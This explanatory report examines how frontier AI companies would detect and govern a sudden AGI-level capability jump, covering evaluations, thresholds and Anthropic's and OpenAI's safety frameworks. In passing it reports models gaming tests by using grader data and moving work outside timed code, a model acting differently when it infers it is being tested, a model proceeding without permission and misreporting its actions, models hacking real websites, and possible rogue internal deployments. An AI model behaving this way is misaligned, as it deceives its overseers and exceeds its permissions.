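# How AI company leaders and boards would respond to a sudden AGI breakthrough

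## What is a sudden AGI breakthrough, and what would leaders have to decide?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are called frontier developers because their models are at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Each new model usually improves on the last by an amount the company can roughly predict, but sometimes the improvement is clearly larger than the past trend led the company to expect. This is called a capability jump. A sudden AGI breakthrough would be a capability jump that produced AGI, or a system so close to it that the people in charge could not rule out that it was AGI.

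No company has yet declared AGI under a formal test, though there have been smaller jumps, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. How leaders would respond to an AGI breakthrough has to be inferred from those two episodes, company rules, an earlier boardroom crisis at OpenAI, and simulations.

### What companies mean by AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, officially defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to work largely by itself and beat people at most of what they are paid to do. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which includes neither condition.

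Google DeepMind's researchers treat AGI as a matter of degree. Their 2023 paper sets out five levels, and the lowest, "Emerging", requires a system only to match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, according to a survey of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic watches the speed of research. It checked whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. A Chinese essay on the disagreement, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), treats research speed as Anthropic's working definition of AGI and judges it incompatible with the other companies' definitions.

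For some years, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced how the two companies planned to determine when that had happened. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn its early investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this that the clause was no longer in effect. Its end removed a strong commercial reason to settle whether OpenAI had built AGI.

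At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed journalists to the age of AGI. According to Huxiu, when one of them asked if this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had any link to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. Astra had just topped the ARC Prize Foundation's test of learning in unfamiliar puzzles, but the foundation said the same day that it was not calling the model AGI. Both positions are defensible, because whether a system is "highly autonomous" depends on how much failure an employer will accept. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but on tasks of only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

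A Spanish-language column, Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), sorts uses of "AGI" into three groups: AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision, AI that people can leave to work alone, like an employee with the office keys, and superintelligence, which surpasses everyone. The term "superintelligence" is also used inconsistently. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) reserves it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", while a US executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to use it for all AI.

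So a system could meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Leaders who waited for the label before acting might wait a long time, or might find that a colleague had already publicly called the system AGI. They would have to act on what the system can do, such as break into computers or replace their own researchers.

### How a frontier model is made

Engineers first pre-train a neural network. They run an enormous body of text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The network picks up languages, facts and programming along the way, though nobody specifies these abilities beforehand. Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and further adjustments make successful approaches more likely. This stage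 turns a text predictor into a system that can carry out long jobs, and developers also use it to instil the behaviour they want.

Along the way they save copies, called snapshots, and run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards so that its evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Outside groups, including some government bodies, run further tests. The company then begins internal deployment, in which its own staff and systems use the model, before releasing it to everyone or to chosen partners. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

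A company can discover a jump at any of these points. An early snapshot may score above the forecast, or a skill may appear midway through reinforcement learning. The jump may also go unnoticed until testers give the finished model better tools, staff start using it, or customers have paid for it. The later the company finds out, the fewer options it has. If it spots the jump during pre-training, all its options are still open. If it learns of the jump from customers, it can still restrict access to a model people have already used, but not if it has published the weights.

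Model development also overlaps. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its leaders could easily be deciding what to do with one model while the next was in training.

### Three routes to a jump

The simplest route to a sudden breakthrough is a training run that produces a more capable model than forecast. Developers predict a new model's test scores by extrapolating from earlier models, accounting for added computing power and better methods. They often combine many test scores into a single index and plot it against time. The forecast can be too low if a new training method works better at full scale than it did in small trials. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, and attributed the excess to causes other than AI speeding up its research.

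AI can also become dangerous in one field without a general breakthrough. A model that gets better at reading and writing code also gets better at finding flaws in it, whether to repair or exploit them, even if its developers never trained it to break into systems. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, yet Anthropic's estimate of its chemical and biological risks hardly changed. A leader who looked only at the model's average score would miss a danger that a security specialist would recognize.

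AI that does AI research could produce a jump in capability spread over several models. Researchers use today's model to write code, run experiments and choose which ideas to try. The next model arrives sooner, is better at the same work, and shortens the wait for the one after. How much this loop speeds up progress depends on what else research needs. Experiments need scarce chips, and good ideas may get harder to find, so progress may not speed up as much as the researchers' work does.

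METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on the loop. Its evaluators spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but even heavily discounted, the reported productivity gain is much larger than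 the acceleration in model improvement.

METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, but readers can't see most of its reasons because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's findings led a number of forecasters to revise their estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to advanced AI, brought their dates forward sharply. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace, and the forecasters derived from this an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (if speed-ups compound, 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4%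 chance of arriving by November.

All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By then, roughly, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet most definitions of AGI. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

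These dates rely heavily on one investigation of one company. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its dates change a good deal too. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had already moved their median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some readers now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he said AI still lacked continuous learning from experience, reliable memory, and reasoning free of basic mistakes.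 His forecast is at the cautious end of this range, and as recently as December 2025 he was predicting five to ten years.

### The decisions

After a sudden breakthrough, leaders would have to decide whether to continue training, whether to let their own staff and systems use the model, whether to release it, and whom to tell. They could go ahead on some of these and hold back on others, and every option carries a risk.

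If the company keeps training, it will build a stronger model before anyone understands the one it has. The stronger model would also be more valuable to steal, and Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably take the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and maybe the weights as well. Pausing training limits both dangers, but it delays the company's work and may let a rival that keeps training take the lead. The company might also give up a stronger tool for safety research.

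Internal use can be risky even though no outsider gets access. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Internal use also drives the research loop. But a company that keeps the model switched off learns less about it. Anthropic discovered some of the problems in its safety processes after its staff had begun using Mythos Preview.

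Releasing a model gives its new abilities to anyone who wants to misuse them, but withholding it keeps them from people who would use them for defence. It also leaves the public and lawmakers to judge AI by weaker systems than the ones that exist. Companies can take steps in between, such as giving a few partners access under restrictive terms. They may also hold a model back for reasons other than it being too capable. OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because in tests the model sometimes continued without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

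Leaders would have to decide whom to tell. A board that hears late cannot oversee the decision, but a chief executive may hesitate to alarm directors over a result that could turn out to be a measurement error. Telling all staff would let more people examine the problem but make a leak more likely. If told, the government may help with security, but it may also give orders. Leaders would also have to decide whether to tell rivals. OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead, which can work only if that project lets OpenAI know how close it is. But the same news could lead a less scrupulous competitor to speed up.

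This trade-off has already come up in what companies tell the public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding details can mislead the public even when every published sentence is true. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR had also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with non-public data, and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

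Leaders may have to make these choices at different times, deciding on training and internal use within days of the first surprising score but on release only after weeks or months. Some choices are also easier to reverse than others. A company can restart a paused run or widen access gradually, but it cannot take back an announcement. Leaders could also withhold a model from the public while they continue training and use the model to develop its successor. To outsiders this would look like restraint, even though AI-driven research was continuing at full speed inside the company. The models behind the acceleration METR measured were also unreleased.

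Companies have two ways to keep such choices from depending on one executive's judgement at the time, a safety framework and a board of directors. A safety framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra duties. It commits the company to safeguards at each threshold, such as monitoring, limits on access or stronger defences against theft. It is meant to make the company work through the difficult questions before anyone has a particular model and launch date to defend. The board oversees the executives and is accountable for whether the company keeps to its stated purpose. It appoints the chief executive and can normally dismiss one.

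## How would leaders know that a jump had happened?

A safety framework takes effect only when someone concludes that a model has reached a threshold, and companies rely mainly on evaluations to judge this. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive. For example, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or outside groups run laboratory studies. A group of senior staff then reviews the results and, without being bound by the scores, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more testing.

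Anthropic tested whether models could automate AI research by giving them research tasks, such as making a program run faster, that any system able to replace researchers could do. A model that failed could not be near the threshold, but one that passed might be near it or still far away.

### How tests miss a jump

By April 2026 Mythos Preview was passing almost all of these tests. On one task it sped up a program 399-fold, and Anthropic counts a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. It also solved all 35 hacking challenges that the company ran from the public Cybench set, on all ten attempts at each. Tests like these are saturated, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one would both get full marks. Anthropic concluded that its research tasks no longer gave any evidence that a model was below the threshold.

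A harder test can show a jump in ability that doesn't show up on a test where models already score near the top. Anthropic's security staff gave Mythos Preview 50 types of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work on the same flaws.

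Scores can also be misleadingly high. If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers without being able to work them out. Researchers call this contamination, and Anthropic discusses it for three public benchmarks in Mythos Preview's System Card. Models can also cheat during a test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. In a task about training speed, it moved the work outside the part of the program the test timed. Anthropic excluded those runs, but a company that failed to spot them could mistake cheating for a jump.

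Testing a model on unpublished problems reduces the risk that it saw the answers in training. An outside partner gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning task whose solution had never been published. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same four.

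Weak testing makes a model look less capable than it is. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up on the program-speed task with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. It achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than Mythos Preview managed with the standard scaffold. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. In an earlier review of its own practices, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Because weak testing can understate capability, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound.

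A model may also perform differently because it can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when it makes a safety or capability test unreliable, and plans either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. In an experiment from Anthropic's August risk report, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), researchers trained an early copy of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by cheating. The copy cheated significantly less when they presented a task as a test of cheating, and it often reasoned that holding back was the desired behaviour. The original model's cheating rate hardly changed. The experiment does not show that released models hide their abilities, because the researchers had trained the copy to chase scores, but it does show that a good result can depend on what the model infers the test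 is for.

Companies can also overlook evidence they already have. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### Trends and staff impressions

Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it judged Mythos Preview largely by the trend in its models' performance and by its staff's impressions. It called the trend evidence "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the staff reports "inherently subjective".

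To measure the trend, Anthropic put about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on a single scale, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. Staff then plotted the company's best models over time and fitted one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three models they chose as the dividing point between the two periods. Mythos Preview's position on the scale was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

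Progress had sped up, perhaps by more than a factor of two, but the trend could not show why. Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause, partly from interviews with the researchers behind the gains. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. The trend also lags by a model generation, because any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research would only show up in its successors.

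The evidence from staff was thin too. Anthropic surveyed 18 people, of whom one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. It relied most on its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying its safety framework, who judged that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

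Anthropic illustrated this judgement with examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, but they don't rule out a large speed-up from a model that people supervise. Anthropic thought such a speed-up unlikely, but was less confident in its overall conclusion than for any earlier model.

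Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It said that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, since 40^0.19 ≈ 2. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The 12-fold gain that staff reported to METR in October would make it about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's findings. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that staff estimates are useful if leaders discount them heavily.

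Leaders would also need to discount raw code output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That does not mean Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast.

In February Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion.

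Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. By then Anthropic had built a new test, CoBench, from problems its own staff had solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The test measures how often a model can find a problem's root cause. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

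On the company's combined index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, though he suspects this is too low. A leader could have cited CoBench to argue that Model 2 was a big step towards automated research, or the index to argue that it was an ordinary improvement.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), gives two ways for a model to cross the company's threshold. One is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A system that could do all their work at ten times the cost would not cross the threshold, but it would if its price halved, even if it became no more capable.

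The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

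Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company uses three times as much computing power each year and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", as if it had trained with nine times the computing power using the old methods. Gains multiply from year to year, so two years of progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The company would therefore have to gain about 81-fold in one year to reach the threshold, and an 18-fold gain would fall far short.

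AI researchers can improve methods much more easily than they can build data centres. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, doubling the pace of progress would require methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of improvement at the usual threefold a year. This helps explain why Anthropic doesn't count a doubling of researchers' productivity as a doubling of progress.

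Even an 81-fold effective scale-up in a year is meant as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worries most about a scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At a rate of ninefold a year, that would take about three to ten and a half years.

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times. In October 2024 it first added a threshold for AI research, and it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or set off an alarm too early. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatic acceleration. A complete rewrite in February 2026 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

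The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress but nobody sees any acceleration. Suppose a company's yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It is trying to detect the start of a runaway loop in which AI improves AI, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

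The clarifications have reasonable explanations, but their timing is grounds for suspicion. The April wording took effect five days before Anthropic used it to conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz considers the newer wording acceptable, but argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and should sometimes follow a rule they now think is wrong, despite the consequences. Otherwise, leaders can always find a reason to conclude that the latest model has not crossed the threshold.

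Even with a precise definition, the measurement would be uncertain. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to a doubling, but its confidence interval extended well below and well above that.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI that improves AI, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace.

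At the 2024 pace, a model generation took about 20 weeks. OpenAI does not say how many months "several" means, and that number greatly affects how much progress could happen before this test is met.

| Time at five times the 2024 pace | New generations of models | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 3 | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 or 7 | 2.5 years |
| 9 months | nearly 10 | 3.75 years |

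These figures exclude the period when research is speeding up. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times normal over a year, that year would add another three years of progress. In Anthropic's terms, six months at five times the normal pace would be an effective scale-up of about 243 times, which is three times the scale-up its threshold requires over a year.

The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the test comes too late. It interprets "several months" as six and estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would occur before the trigger, even if research sped up no further. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is met only once AI is better at research than the best people, which leaves little time to prepare. OpenAI also gives no measure for either test. The pace of recent progress is uncertain too. When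 the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast pre-training is becoming more efficient, the top of its confidence interval was three times the bottom. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only category of danger in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated.

OpenAI's best reply is that its High threshold is meant to come much earlier than Critical and prompt investment in security and safety research. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and promises "extreme caution" with models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Models that pose little danger could also trigger a much lower threshold. In the online discussion *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line*, one participant points out that a very large gap separates acing benchmarks from posing a serious risk, which makes clear red lines hard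 to draw.

This reply is convincing when progress is gradual and forecasts have time to be useful, but it is much weaker for a sudden breakthrough, which by definition the company did not forecast.

The critic would instead halt development when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. The advantage of this red line is that outsiders could check it. Astra managed tasks of about 12 hours in September. If that length doubles every 3.5 months, as the critic assumes, it would reach two months of working time in early 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then, so this red line might also come too late, although faster research would mean models reach it sooner.

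### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

When tests are saturated and thresholds are vague, leaders will often not know whether a model has crossed one. They can wait for evidence that it has, or take precautions until they have evidence that it has not. Anthropic moved towards precaution in October 2024, when it began to require itself to show that its models were far enough from each threshold.

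OpenAI took this approach with Astra. Its Critical threshold for hacking includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had only expert opinions and a few days of test results, but it was already tightening security and had begun pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Waiting for a firm finding would have delayed the company's response by at least 11 days.

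Anthropic has applied the same principle unevenly. It was unsure whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied strong protections anyway. When it became hard to rule out automated entry-level research, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for each much stronger model. But for the more serious threshold of dramatic acceleration, it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the line, despite having less confidence than ever. One possible reason is that the framework attaches much more demanding plans to automated research, whereas the weapons protections were mostly in place already.

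How likely a jump must seem before leaders respond should depend on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. If they believe that missing a real jump would do a hundred times as much damage as taking unnecessary precautions, they should act once they think the chance of a jump is above about 1%. Both kinds of damage are hard to estimate. A false alarm usually wastes time and money, but the damage from a late alarm may be irreversible, because someone may already have stolen the model or used it to build a stronger one.

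False alarms do more harm when they are frequent. Anthropic once had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 it decided that these abilities did not justify stronger protections, and that reaching the threshold should only prompt further testing. It also used to test its models every three months, but found that this left staff too little time to test thoroughly.

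Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. Anthropic uses AI to monitor its staff's use of models for signs of misbehaviour, with a second stage that discards most of the warnings to leave about 50 cases a week for people to review. According to Mowshowitz, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two types of case it also discarded most of the real problems.

Companies can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its thresholds. When the evidence is weak, leaders can restrict access to a model and order more tests, and wait for stronger evidence before they halt training. But if models keep scoring near the maximum on those tests, leaders may never get stronger evidence, and the company could go on taking small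 precautions with each new model while it trains the next.

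## What do the companies' safety frameworks tell leaders to do?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. After a sudden breakthrough, leaders would want to know whether they had promised to stop and what could release them from that promise. Anthropic's answer was fairly clear in 2023 but has since become much less clear.

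### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out increasingly strict groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and tied them to levels of ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic retained this commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024.

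The promise affected everyday work because Anthropic could not launch a more capable model until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic says this pressure led it to develop the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. But it had defined only the lower safety levels in detail. Even in 2023, it expected that one company might not be able to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone, such as making its models robust against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time those levels applied, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

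By early 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this was not happening. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to change that. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove them dangerous. A large laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the matter, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Some protections also looked unachievable. RAND, a US research organisation, describes a security level that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

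On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without the promise. The company says it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with by defining them loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its main argument was that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

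The argument holds only if rivals are close, less careful, and unlikely to slow down in response, and if the company's safety research needs the strongest models. A company with a long lead can pause for a while and stay first, and a pause by a company far behind changes little because that company does not set the pace. The argument also leaves out the effect on governments, which would have unusually strong evidence that the danger was real if a leading company gave up a great deal to stop training. Creating that kind of shared alarm was one of Anthropic's original aims for its thresholds.

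Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new version to have some influence on the company, but thinks its basic design principle is flexibility.

Anthropic clarified in April, in reply to readers' questions, that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its written commitments don't cover. It used this freedom in 2026, when it delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. So Anthropic's leaders can pause without a rule that requires it, but the old promise would have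 mattered if they did not want to.

### What Anthropic promises instead

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026 and still current in mid-November, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated AI research, the one a sudden AGI breakthrough would be most likely to cross.

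Anthropic's own plans there are mostly projects. It will fund ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls having "eyes on everything". It will systematically assess how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their internal workings. It will also test its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find holes in them, and publish the results.

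Its recommendations for the industry specify outcomes to achieve. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including a group backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for malicious employees with the highest level of access, which probably requires controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. The developer should also show that the model has not acquired dangerous goals, and should be suspicious of its own evidence, since AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

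Anthropic could complete all of its projects and still have a model that a foreign state could steal. The company accepts this, saying it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Its plans for the threshold don't require it to stop training.

Anthropic now relies on publicity to put pressure on itself. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and it reports whether it has met them. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal,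 ran the test and judged the result itself. It says it will strive not to lower goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must say how dangerous its models are, what protections they have, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misaligned behaviour than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this, which may be well after staff have begun using the model.

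Once a model crosses the automated research threshold, a company that heavily redacts its report must also give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who may publish disagreements. Those disagreements can embarrass the company, but the reviewer cannot block a decision.

All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it quickly. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

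### When Anthropic has promised to delay

Anthropic keeps only part of its old promise, in an appendix with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Its duties to delay apply only to models it calls "highly capable," meaning those past the automated research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
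| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anything else | No duty to delay |

The last row is not part of Anthropic's appendix, but it follows from the other three. It covers the situation leaders are most likely to face, in which a rival is close and may not be careful. It also covers cases where Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence. By contrast, it applies the protections even when it is unsure whether a model can help make weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack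 the information to tell which situation it is in.

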